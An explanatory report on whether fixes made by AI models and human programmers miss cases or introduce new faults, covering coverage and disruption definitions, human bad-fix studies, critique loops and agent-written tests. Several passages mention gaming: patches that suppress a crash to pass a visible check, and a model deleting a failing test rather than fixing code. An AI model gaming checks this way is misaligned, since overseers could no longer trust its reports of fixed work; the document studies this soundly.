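# Do AI models that fix reported flaws introduce new ones elsewhere?

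## What a bad fix is: missed cases and new faults

AI models now do a large share of software repair. A failing test, a user's complaint or a security report points to a flaw, a model edits the program, and another check shows whether the flaw is gone. A fix can miss part of the flaw, and it can also break something that worked before, sometimes far from the lines that changed.

Programmers had this trouble long before language models existed, but the volume of AI-written code has grown. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In April, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's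 new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May. Both companies sell AI, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out. In a survey by the firm Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

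Much of this work is repair. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude models shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. Fixing errors at this scale is useful, but even a low rate of damage per fix could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

### Tests, reviews and loops

A bug is a fault in a program's code that makes some of its outputs wrong. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with what the programmer intended. *Back to the Future!* (2023), a study of a standard collection of Java bugs, calls a test "fault-triggering" if it fails while a bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. Repairs often start from such a test. The resulting edit is the patch, or fix, and the flaw that prompted it is the flagged flaw.

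Passing the test that exposed the fault is weak evidence that the rest of the program still works. Careful programmers therefore also rerun the older tests, including those for features the patch should not have affected. This is called regression testing, and a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Regressions can appear in unexpected places because a program's functions call one another and share data. *Change Impact Graphs*, which proposes a way to trace such effects, describes how changing one part of a system may cause sudden failures in parts that nobody has edited.

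Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so many teams add code review, in which another person, or now a model, reads a change before it joins the shared code. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Review has also become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This could mean that the code got worse or that reviewers became warier.

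In a critique loop, a person or program criticizes or tests the work, a model revises it, and the cycle repeats. People use the same loop on reports and other documents, but most of the evidence comes from software because a document can't be executed to see whether it still works. Results depend heavily on which checks feed the loop. A visible check is a test or critic whose verdict goes back to the model while it revises. A held-out check is one the evaluator keeps outside the loop and uses afterwards to judge whether the work meets its real goal.

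The gap between visible and held-out checks matters most for vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker can exploit, because an attacker who finds one input blocked will try similar ones. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI patching tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. If the only visible check is whether a particular input still crashes the program, a patch that suppresses the crash passes.

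### Coverage and disruption

In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010), Gu, Barr and colleagues set out to define a bad fix exactly. They treat a program as a function from a set of possible inputs, I, to outputs. Old is the buggy version, New is the patched version, and Ideal is the version that always gives the intended output. They describe the bug by a condition, φ, that the program should satisfy but sometimes violates. These definitions give three sets, written here in slightly simplified notation.

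- The triggering inputs: T = { i in I : Old(i) violates φ }
- The covered inputs: C = { i in T : New(i) satisfies φ }
- The disruption: D = { i in I but not in T : New(i) ≠ Ideal(i) }

Coverage is how much of T is in C. An ideal fix covers all of T and disrupts nothing, so C = T and D = ∅.

A calendar program illustrates these sets. Suppose it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and a user complains that it gives February 1900 twenty-nine days. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so for the years 1601 to 2400 the triggering inputs are 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Three different patches would satisfy the user. Patch A adds a special case for 1900, which fixes one of the six inputs and breaks nothing. Patch B stops treating any century year as a leap year, which fixes all six but breaks 2000 and 2400. Patch C applies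 the rule about 400 and is ideal, because it fixes all six and breaks nothing.

Patch A is an incomplete fix. Kim, Sinha and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes*, describe the same failing as a related manifestation of the bug that remains unfixed. Patch A is neither better nor worse than Patch B under the ordering that Gu and colleagues propose. One fix is better than another only if it covers at least the same inputs and its disruption lies within the other's, and each patch meets only one of these conditions. The definitions don't specify which years matter, so the people who use the calendar have to judge that to choose between the patches.

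As written, the formula for disruption, D, includes any input outside T that the new program gets wrong, even if the old program got it wrong too. Gu and colleagues clearly mean only new errors, since they head the definition "introduced bugs". Adding the requirement Old(i) = Ideal(i) limits disruption to inputs that the program handled correctly before the patch and handles wrongly after it.

In practice, nobody has the Ideal program, so Gu and colleagues use two substitutes. First, they run the patched program on the project's test suite and count each failure. Then they feed random inputs to the old and patched versions, exclude those that trigger the flagged flaw, and count each difference in output. The second step assumes that the old program was mostly right, which is reasonable for software already in use. But it counts accidental improvements as disruptions and cannot detect errors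 that both versions share.

Having to write down the condition φ is also a limitation. This is easy when the bug is a crash, much harder for a complaint such as "the results page is confusing", and probably impossible for most faults in an essay or a policy report.

Recent work on AI repair applies much the same standard. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, David Wheeler asks whether AI systems produce fixes that fully remove a vulnerability, add no others and leave the program's functions intact. He acknowledges that it is hard to determine how good they are at this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, count a patch as successful if it closes all known exploit paths and makes no erroneous change to the application's behavior. Their definition covers only known paths,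 since nobody can list all of T outside toy examples.

### Three fixes for one bug

Gu and colleagues take their main example from Rhino, an open-source JavaScript interpreter. JavaScript let programmers define a fallback method, `__noSuchMethod__`, which the interpreter was supposed to run instead of raising an error when a script called a method that did not exist. Rhino did not support it. The patch that finally added support had fewer than 100 lines, but it took three attempts over three months, and developers had to reopen the bug twice.

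The first fix added code that found the fallback method and passed the call to it, but only if the call was not a tail call. A tail call is a call that a function makes last, so the interpreter can discard its record of that function before starting the new one. This requires slightly different handling. The programmer knew that something was missing and left the comment "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL" in the code. The fix passed the original test case, which involved an ordinary call. Scripts that reached a missing method through a tail call still failed, so C was smaller than T.

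For the second fix, the programmer removed the restriction and added code for tail calls. This patch handled every input that had triggered the original bug, but it failed regression testing. Gu and colleagues do not name the behavior that broke, but they class the result as a disruption because the fix removed the original bug and introduced new ones. A third version resolved the bug and passed the regression tests.

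All three versions handle the original failing input. If a critique loop could check only that input, it would have stopped after the first fix and reported success. If it could also check the tail-call case, it would have stopped after the second. Only the project's older tests, written for other purposes, showed that the second fix broke existing behavior, and without a test for that behavior, the fix would have looked correct.

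Gu and colleagues built a prototype tool, Fixation, to find cases that a fix misses. It starts from the known failing run and works backwards to the conditions under which the program reaches the failure. It then analyzes the patched program under those conditions, treating variables as ranges of possible values, and looks for an input that still fails. On the first Rhino fix, it found the missed tail-call case in under a second, after examining one of 30 paths through the code. This was an easy test, because the researchers had first cut the code down by hand and rewritten its conditions in terms of integers. The tool caught all six of the bad fixes they tried it on.

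Human programmers wrote these patches. Bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs across the projects in the survey, so Rhino was not an outlier.

### New faults and old ones

A fault found after a patch was not necessarily caused by it. Suppose the calendar program has always rejected a year typed with a space after it, and a user first reports this in the week after a repair. The user would think the bug was new. Distinguishing an old fault like this from a missed case or a regression requires running the old version as well as the patched one, because in the patched version all three appear as an input that gives the wrong result.

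| Input | Patch | Result before | Result after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | A | Wrong | Wrong | The flagged flaw remains |
| 2000 | B | Right | Wrong | The patch broke something |
| "1996" with a space after it | A or B | Wrong | Wrong | An older flaw came to notice |

Only the year 2000 shows disruption. The other two inputs gave wrong results both before and after the patch, and they differ only in whether they belong to the flaw it was supposed to remove. Whether an input belongs to a flaw can be a matter of judgment. In another Rhino case, two bugs sat close together, one just outside a loop and one inside it. The failing input exposed the outer bug, and the first committed fix resolved only that one. The fix did not introduce the inner bug, which Gu and colleagues count as missed coverage. A programmer who regarded the two as separate bugs could fairly say that the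 fix did its job and that the inner bug was an older flaw that needed its own report.

A patch can also expose an old fault. If a program always crashes at its third step, a fault in the fifth step never shows. Once a patch fixes the crash, the program reaches the fifth step and fails there. Although this later failure appears only because of the patch, it is not a disruption by the definition above, because the input already gave a wrong result before the patch.

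Old flaws matter more as the search for them speeds up. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to secure important software, one Claude model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. When that many old faults are found at once, the number of known flaws in a program can rise steeply even if its quality stays the same or improves. Anyone who counted only the bug reports that followed AI patches would blame the patches for many faults that predate them. Anyone who counted only the flagged flaws that disappeared would make the opposite error, crediting Patch B with six repairs and missing the two years it broke.

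### Three views of AI repair

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how AI models affect the work they repair. One view is that their bad fixes are ordinary maintenance errors, the same missed cases and new faults in nearby code that human programmers have always produced. Another is that AI repair improves work on balance, as long as reliable checks test each edit and reject the harmful ones. A third is that repeated rounds of critique and revision optimize for ending the objections, which makes the work serve its purpose less well.

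## The view that these are ordinary maintenance errors, as human patches suggest

Anyone who edits a system they only partly understand will sometimes break it, and that may be enough to explain the new flaws that AI models introduce. A model that receives a bug report and a few files is in much the same position as a programmer in the first week of a new job, who can see the code that fails but doesn't know everything that depends on it.

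The pressures of repair work make such mistakes more likely. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) looked for both human and technical causes of bad fixes. They blamed tight schedules, which leave developers little time to think and testers little time to rerun old tests, as Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) recount in *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities*. Fixing a bug is also a narrower job than building a feature. A developer may focus only on the reported bug, because a manager will judge the work by whether that bug goes away. The person who fixes it is often not the person who knows the code best.

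### Small risks add up

A simple calculation shows how much damage can come from small risks. Suppose an edit can affect 50 behaviors that nobody complained about, and breaks each one with probability 0.005, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 survive is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 78%. The chance of at least one new fault is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 0.22

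or about 22%. Whoever made this edit handled each behavior correctly 99.5% of the time and was not optimizing against anything. Even so, more than one such edit in five would do some damage.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a better understanding of the code halved the risk per behavior, the chance of a new fault would fall to about 12%. If the risk stayed at 0.005 but the edit could affect only ten behaviors, the chance would be about 5%. The result also assumes that behaviors break independently. If all 50 relied on one shared function and could only break together, the chance would be only 0.5%, but a fault would be much worse because it would break all of them. Most real programs probably fall between these two cases.

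These numbers are invented, and other choices would give almost any rate, so the calculation can't confirm the view. But it does show that a damage rate of 5% or 20% is not, by itself, a sign of anything unusual. Human programmers provide a better test, because researchers have been counting their bad fixes for years.

### How often human fixes go wrong

The highest rates come from operating systems. Yin and colleagues studied Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system that had been in development for 12 years. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release and judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of them incorrect, counting only mistakes that had affected users. Almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, according to a summary of the paper in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). The sampled bugs were probably harder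 to fix than most, because they had already got past the developers' own tests.

Fixes for concurrency bugs were wrong most often, at 39%. These bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which runs first. Programmers often prevent this with locks, which make one part wait for another, but a badly placed lock can leave two parts waiting for each other forever. A fix for either problem can easily cause the other. Concurrency bugs are also hard to trigger on demand. *SoK* (2026), a review of how Linux kernel bugs get from discovery to repair, examined 6,946 fixed bugs and found that 44.7% of the concurrency bugs came with no program that could reproduce them, compared with 22.4% of other bugs. Without such a program, a developer can't easily confirm that a fix removed even the reported flaw.

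Gu and colleagues looked for bad fixes among bugs that developers had closed and then reopened. Based on the comments in these bug reports, they attributed 66% of the reopenings in the Ant project to bad fixes, 73% in AspectJ and 80% in Rhino. Some programmers acknowledged the mistake themselves, including one who said, "Oops, missed one code path."

Gu and colleagues' headline figure of 9% is a share of all 31,201 bugs in the Apache database, not of all fixes, although later papers have quoted it as a share of fixes. It counts 1,977 bad fixes and another 830 reports that duplicated them. Without the duplicates, the share is 6.3%. The method misses any bad fix that did not lead to a reopened report, and Gu and colleagues say they can't tell how many there were. It probably undercounts new faults the most, since a user who finds that an unrelated feature has stopped working is more likely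 to file a new report than to reopen the old one.

Security fixes are easier to trace because each publicly disclosed vulnerability receives an identifier (a CVE), and the US National Vulnerability Database often links it to the code change that fixed it. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used these links to collect 4,080 changes that fixed 3,094 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix.

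This search found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one change. Li and Paxson set aside 242 whose changes all came within 24 hours, since developers often split a single fix into pieces. They then read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems, and 11 had neither, because the later changes only tidied the code or added tests and documentation. Scaling these results up to all the vulnerabilities gives an estimate of about 7% with incomplete fixes and 5% with fixes that introduced a new error. With a sample of only 50, the 95% margin of error means the second figure could be from about 3% to 7%.

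The new errors came to light sooner than the incomplete fixes. Li and Paxson report a median of 33 days between a regressive fix and its correction, compared with 181.5 days for an incomplete one. A likely reason is that users notice when a feature breaks, while a partly fixed security hole may go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

Two later studies covered more vulnerabilities. In one, *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used an automated search to find that 476 of 8,100 security patches (5.9%) needed a later patch to complete or correct them. In 84.6% of these cases, the public record did not mention that a second patch was necessary, so anyone who applied the listed patch could reasonably have thought the vulnerability was fixed.

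Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found that 1,646 of 25,113 vulnerabilities had more than one listed patch, and sorted all 1,646 by hand. The most common reason was harmless, as developers in 830 cases had to patch several versions of a program or several related projects separately. But 641 vulnerabilities (about 2.6% of the 25,113) had an incomplete fix, and 119 (about 0.5%) had a fix that introduced a new bug.

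### When a fix needs another fix

A bad fix needs its own repair, which can also go wrong. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced this process through 1,579 regressions and the 2,630 code changes that caused or fixed them in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. They call it a chain when a change that fixes one regression causes another.

One chain of regressions occurred in the driver for Intel graphics chips. A change meant to deal with firmware failures on some computers caused a crash when software tried to use nonexistent entries in a table of graphics memory. Developers fixed the crash on two families of chips, the i915 and i945, by restricting access to the valid part of the table. On a third family, the i830, the new code failed to detect the table's size. The fix for the i830 caused another regression, and one more change ended the chain 290 days after the first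 report. Daniel Vetter, the driver's main developer, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

The toy calculation describes this kind of work quite well. Each family of chips adds another behavior that the edit can break, and no developer has every machine to test on. Across the study, 85.8% of the bugs on chains were in drivers, power management and other code close to the hardware. Most were ordinary functional faults, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to a lack of regression tests for the changed code.

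Of the 1,542 changes in the study that fixed a regression, 60 (about 3.9%) are known to have caused another. *SoK*'s more recent figures are similar. At least 4.1% of the fixes in its collection repaired another fix in the collection, and at least 2.1% later needed repair themselves.

If bad fixes are ordinary errors, each new fix should carry about the same risk as the last, and long chains should be rare. Of the 100 chains that Xiao and colleagues found, only five reached the greatest length, three bugs and their fixes. This is close to what a steady risk of about 4% per fix would give, though the comparison is rough because many of the chains overlap. The risk also varied widely across the kernel, since some code is much harder to change safely. A single cluster in the code that manages power and hardware settings accounted for 24 of the 100 chains.

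Fixes are not the only code changes that cause regressions. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024) cites earlier research which found that up to half of all Linux kernel bugs were regressions, and that new or altered features caused more than half of those regressions. This supports the view that the risk comes from editing a complicated system, whatever the reason for the edit.

### Why the rates differ

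| Study | What it counted | Rate | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes that affected users | 14.8–24.4% | Sampled fixes for bugs found after release |
| Gu and colleagues | Bad fixes behind reopened bugs, with duplicate reports | 9% | All bugs in the Apache database |
| Li and Paxson | Incomplete fixes; fixes that introduced errors | 7%; 5% | Fixed vulnerabilities |
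| Woo and colleagues | Patches that needed a supplementary patch | 5.9% | Security patches |
| *SoK* | Fixes that repaired another fix | At least 4.1% | Fixes for Linux kernel bugs |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fixes that caused another regression | 3.9% | Fixes for Linux regressions |
| Qi and colleagues | Incomplete fixes; fixes that introduced bugs | 2.6%; 0.5% | Vulnerabilities with listed patches |

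The highest rate in this table is about 50 times the lowest, but much of that difference comes from what each study counted as a bad fix, so it is weak evidence of how careful the programmers were. Yin and colleagues counted incomplete fixes together with fixes that broke something else, so their 24.4% is not an estimate of how often a fix damages working code. Among the studies that counted new faults separately, Li and Paxson's 5% and Xiao and colleagues' 3.9% are fairly close, even though the first covers vulnerabilities in hundreds of projects and the second covers regressions in Linux.

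Qi and colleagues' 0.5% is much lower than Li and Paxson's 5%, even though both studies started from the same database. The most likely explanation is that Li and Paxson looked harder for later corrections. Qi and colleagues used only the patches listed in the database, while Li and Paxson also searched the projects' own histories, which raised the share of vulnerabilities with more than one change from 11.5% to 22.0%. Database staff rarely return to an entry after publishing it, so a correction that arrives months later may never appear there.

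Changes in record-keeping can make bad fixes seem to disappear. Among vulnerabilities given identifiers after 2020, Qi and colleagues found none whose first patch had introduced another vulnerability. Developers almost certainly didn't stop making this mistake in 2020. Qi and colleagues connect the result with rules that put more emphasis on giving each new flaw its own identifier. Under such rules, a flaw caused by a patch gets a separate entry, so a search for entries with several patches will miss it.

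Kernel bugs stay hidden for more than two years on average, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, which also describes a 2024 fix that a security researcher bypassed a year later. A study that ended a few months after that fix would have counted it as sound. All of these rates include only faults that somebody noticed, so most are best read as minimums. Comparing human and AI patches would therefore mean little unless both sets had been through the same checks for the same length of time.

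### How people get fixes wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel in detail. They found the cases by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect". The search could find only failures that someone had noticed and described in those terms, so it can't show how often security fixes fail. Liu and colleagues found three common causes of the failures.

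Some developers mistook a symptom for the underlying flaw. In the kernel's code for SCTP, a network protocol, an assertion was crashing the system. An assertion deliberately stops a program when something the programmer assumed turns out to be false. The developer replaced the assertion with a jump to the error-handling code, and the crash went away, but the kernel could now release the same memory twice, which is itself a vulnerability. In another case, a developer added a check for a missing value that had caused a crash. The real problem was a missing lock, so a later patch replaced the check with a lock.

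Other developers understood the bug but overlooked similar code. A fix for a flaw in file permissions changed many of the kernel's file systems but missed one, tmpfs. Code written after a fix can also lack it. In 2017, developers corrected a memory flaw on a dozen types of processor. When others added support for a new type in 2018, they reintroduced the flaw by reusing existing code without carrying over the correction.

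The third cause was a new mistake in the fix itself. One flaw let leftover contents of the kernel's memory leak out through two unused fields in a data structure. Setting both fields to zero would have stopped the leak, and the patch added these two lines:

```
tcm->tcm__pad1 = 0;
tcm->tcm__pad1 = 0;
```

One human patch was meant to stop two fields from leaking, but its second line cleared the first field again instead of `tcm__pad2`, which kept leaking. Nobody noticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues class this as a new semantic error, meaning that the code does something other than what the developer meant. It was not a disruption, because `tcm__pad2` had already been leaking before the patch.

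Qi and colleagues describe a fix that introduced a new bug. Illegal characters in the name of a network device could crash the Linux kernel, so a developer added a call to an existing function that checks names. That function returns a negative number for an error and zero or more for an acceptable name. The developer assumed that only zero meant success and wrote `if (err)` instead of `if (err < 0)`. The patched kernel then rejected most valid names. The error came from not knowing one fact about a function written elsewhere, which is the kind of mistake to expect if these are ordinary maintenance errors.

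Inattention may matter as much as ignorance. Braz and colleagues studied 72 bug fixes at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that together introduced 78 vulnerabilities. Developers discussed the security effects of the fix in only five of the 72 bug reports. The researchers also interviewed five of the developers, who were mostly concerned with the complexity of the bug and pressure from the community to fix it. They did not worry much about introducing vulnerabilities and expected automated tools to catch them, but such tools helped to find only about 30% of the vulnerabilities. The study can't show whether more discussion would have helped, because it included only fixes that went wrong, and developers may discuss security just as rarely when their fixes turn out well.

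### What the view predicts

If bad fixes are ordinary errors, greater skill and better knowledge of the code should reduce the damage they do. Someone who knows the code well is less likely to break each behavior that an edit affects, and can often find an edit that affects fewer of them. Likewise, an AI model that can read the tests and the code that calls a faulty function should do less damage than the same model given only the function, and a more capable model should do less damage than a weaker one on the same task. The reason for an edit should matter little, so a bug fix and a new feature should be about equally dangerous if they change similar code to a similar extent.

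The human studies support this prediction less than one might expect. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Whether this means newcomers make more mistakes depends on their share of all fixes. If they wrote 10% of all fixes, their error rate was more than three times that of other developers, but if they wrote 27%, it was the same.

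Qi and colleagues, however, found that when the first patch for a vulnerability introduced another, the person who submitted it was almost always highly experienced, and typically a founder, core developer or early collaborator on the project. But senior people may submit most of the security patches in these projects, in which case they would account for most of the bad ones even if they were more careful than other contributors.

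Experts also tend to get the hardest work, so a simple comparison of error rates could make the best programmers look careless. Xiao and colleagues found that developers responsible for more than one part of the kernel had a share of the bugs on chains about 2.3 times their share of isolated regressions. None of these studies compared newcomers and veterans on fixes of similar difficulty, which a fair test would require. The senior developers' mistakes still show that experience doesn't eliminate the risk.

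The condition of the code seems to matter too. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes the software consultant Capers Jones, who estimated that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, but that the figure has exceeded 20% for very complex and poorly structured programs. This fits the view, because such programs are harder to understand. However, the figures are an expert's estimate, and repairs to such programs might also cause more new defects because each edit affects more of the code.

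A more serious difficulty is that human programmers may have some of the same incentives that people worry about in AI models. If a manager judges a programmer by whether the reported bug goes away, the programmer has a reason to stop looking once it does. The developer who removed the SCTP crash may not have understood its cause, or may have stopped once the crash was gone, and the code would look the same either way. Human error rates therefore probably include some errors that come from focusing on the reported bug. These rates show that bad fixes were common long before AI, but they don't show how many would have been prevented by better knowledge of the code.

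## The view that fixing with reliable checks improves work on balance

People who think AI repair improves work on balance trust checks more than the model's skill. They accept that models will write some bad patches, but they expect tests to stop most of them. An editor who doesn't know everything that depends on a piece of code can still avoid damaging it if checks catch the harmful edits before anyone relies on them.

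### Keeping only the edits that pass

Writing a program amounts to claiming that it behaves as intended for every input. A failing test is a counterexample to that claim. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose conjectures and try to refute them. Each round of repair removes a counterexample, and a rule about which edits to keep stops the old ones from coming back:

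1. Run every available check on the current version and record which ones it passes.
2. Have the model edit the work to fix a check that fails.
3. Run every check again. Keep the edit only if the new version passes everything the old one passed, plus at least one check that the old one failed. Otherwise, restore the old version.
4. Repeat until every check passes or the model runs out of attempts.

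Let P₀ be the set of checks that the original passes, and Pₖ the set that the work passes after k accepted edits. The rule then guarantees that

P₀ ⊂ P₁ ⊂ P₂ ⊂ …

where each set contains all of the one before it and at least one more check. The work can never lose a check it has passed, and with n checks there can be at most n accepted edits. None of this depends on how good the model is. A poor model would simply have more of its edits rejected, and might never get one accepted.

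The argument depends most on the premise that the checks cover what matters. In the calendar example, Patch B fixed 1900 by treating no century year as a leap year. If the test suite includes the year 2000, the rule rejects this patch. If it includes only 1900, the rule accepts the patch and the calendar gets 2000 and 2400 wrong. The guarantee holds in both cases because it covers only the years in the tests.

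The checks must also be correct and give the same verdict each time they run on the same version. The model must not be able to change them, since deleting a failing test is often easier than fixing the code.

Even incomplete checks can help a lot. In the invented example, an edit could affect 50 behaviors and broke each with probability 0.005, so it had about a 22% chance of breaking at least one. If tests protect 40 of those behaviors, the rule rejects about 18% of edits, and an accepted edit has only about a 5% chance of breaking one of the other ten. However, the rule doesn't stop these unnoticed faults from accumulating, and after ten accepted edits the chance of at least one would be about 39%.

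### From self-criticism to running the code

Early critique loops often had no outside check. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) trace the standard loop of generating, criticizing and revising to two methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, a single model wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it. In Reflexion, a model that had failed at a task wrote a note about what went wrong and read it before trying again.

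Loops that rely only on the model's own judgment have a much weaker record. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that, without external feedback, models largely could not correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. This is not very surprising, since a model that doesn't know the right answer may also be unable to tell that its own is wrong. The survey concludes "no external signal, no reliable improvement", and reports that nearly all new systems base their critiques on something outside the model, such as running the code or looking up a source.

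This limits how far the optimistic view applies outside software. The survey also covers a study of literary translation in which nine models revised documents across seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent. A model can make a translation read better without an outside check, but finding mistranslated sentences requires comparing the translation with the source text.

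At the other extreme are proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal proof. Chen and colleagues say that these allow many rounds of repair with essentially no risk of accepting a wrong improvement. This is about as close as anyone gets to the guarantee above, but someone still has to state the right theorem. If the theorem says only that a function always returns a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it.

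Most software has only ordinary tests, which check particular cases. By 2024, researchers were giving models test results and records of the program's execution, and reporting better code. But each round of feedback also gives the model another attempt, so a higher success rate after several rounds doesn't show that the feedback helped.

### A placebo for feedback

İşcan tried to separate the two with a placebo. The study used 290 cases, each pairing a programming problem with a small model that had already failed it in eight attempts. The models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies use for serious repair. In each case, the model got four new attempts under each of five conditions, and the case counted as solved only if a program passed both the public tests and other tests the model never saw.

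When the models were given only their own failed program, they solved eight cases. Adding generic advice, laid out like real feedback, raised this to 11. Replacing the advice with inputs and outputs from up to six failed tests raised it to 26. When the models were given these test results without the program, they solved 15. Since the advice and the test results had the same layout, the increase from 11 to 26 is decent evidence that the content of the feedback mattered.

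But the models also solved 26 cases when they saw only the original problem and started afresh. A likely explanation is that seeing the failed program led them to repeat the same mistake, and the test results did little more than offset that effect. İşcan does not treat the tie as proof that the two methods are equally good. The placebo also did better than real facts in a separate sample of 60 cases, so the advantage of real facts may not be robust.

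The study has two further limits as evidence for the optimistic view. Every case began with a program that failed its tests, so the results don't measure how often feedback leads a model to break a correct program. Also, when the models were given the program and the facts, they passed the public tests in 35 cases but the hidden tests in only 26, so about a quarter of the apparent successes had errors that the public tests missed.

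### When the test is wrong

Larger models have done better, though not with every kind of test. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides repair between two AI agents. A test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code, then writes a test without seeing any proposed patch. A controlling program confirms that the faulty code fails the test, then freezes the test. A repair agent writes a patch and revises it until it passes, up to five times.

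The work is divided this way because a model that misreads a bug report may write a wrong patch and then a wrong test that the patch passes. For one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the first patch checked the type of a value but didn't check for an empty list, which Python treats as false. The independently written test revealed the omission, and the next patch fixed it.

The researchers scored the final patches on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. The official tests, hidden from the agents, cover both the reported bug and features that already worked, so a patch that breaks one of those features fails. For comparison, they also ran the loop with feedback from official tests of the reported bug. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved. GPT-5.6 was a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and the Qwen model is a much smaller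 open model with 35 billion parameters.

| Repair model | Benchmark | Who wrote the test | No test | Written test | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Verified | GPT-5.6 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | Pro | GPT-5.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen | Verified | GPT-5.6 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen | Verified | Qwen | 61.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

The two Qwen rows are the most informative, because the repair model was the same and only the source of the tests changed. GPT-5.6's tests improved the result by about four points, while Qwen's own tests lowered it by about as much. Only 22.2% of Qwen's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. A bad test can reject a correct patch, and the model may then change code that was already right. Further training raised Qwen's figure to 62.2%. When the repair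 agent had also been trained further, the resulting tests raised the share of resolved issues from 68.3% to 72.6%.

The gain on SWE-bench Pro was probably small because the test agent's tests covered too little of what each fix had to do. The agent concentrated on one behavior per issue, while Pro's issues have on average about 14 official tests for the behavior to be fixed, compared with three on Verified. Tao and colleagues offer this explanation, but note that the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

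These results support the optimistic view, with some reservations. The loop used more computing than a single attempt, and İşcan's study suggests that fresh attempts alone might have produced some of the gain. The loop also didn't apply the full acceptance rule, because it stopped when a patch passed the new test, whether or not the project's older tests still passed. The scores are net figures, so revision could have spoiled some correct patches even where the score rose by four points.

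### Taking people out of review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents able to write tests and repair code against them can already replace the people who approve changes. Human review takes up 10–15% of developers' working time at large organizations, and research at Microsoft found that it rarely catches deep errors in logic. Monperrus expects people to do even worse with AI-written code, which can run to hundreds of lines, because they will tend to approve it if it looks right and passes the tests. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in when the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

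The argument about human reviewers is fairly convincing, and it fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews slowed down after firms adopted AI agents. There is less evidence that agents would do better. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, where the best systems went from resolving under 2% of issues to more than 70% in about two years. Those scores are based on tests, so they show that agents can write patches that pass, but not that agents can spot a harmful patch that passes.

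Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. How much this helps depends on how independent they are. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful edits and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same edits, 20% still get through.

### What the patching programs promise

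The companies with the largest patching programs have not gone as far as Monperrus. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to triage and report bugs, then design and deploy patches. By May, outside security firms, or in a minority of cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated as serious, and 90.6% proved real. The update describes this process in detail but gives no comparable procedure for confirming that a patch is sound.

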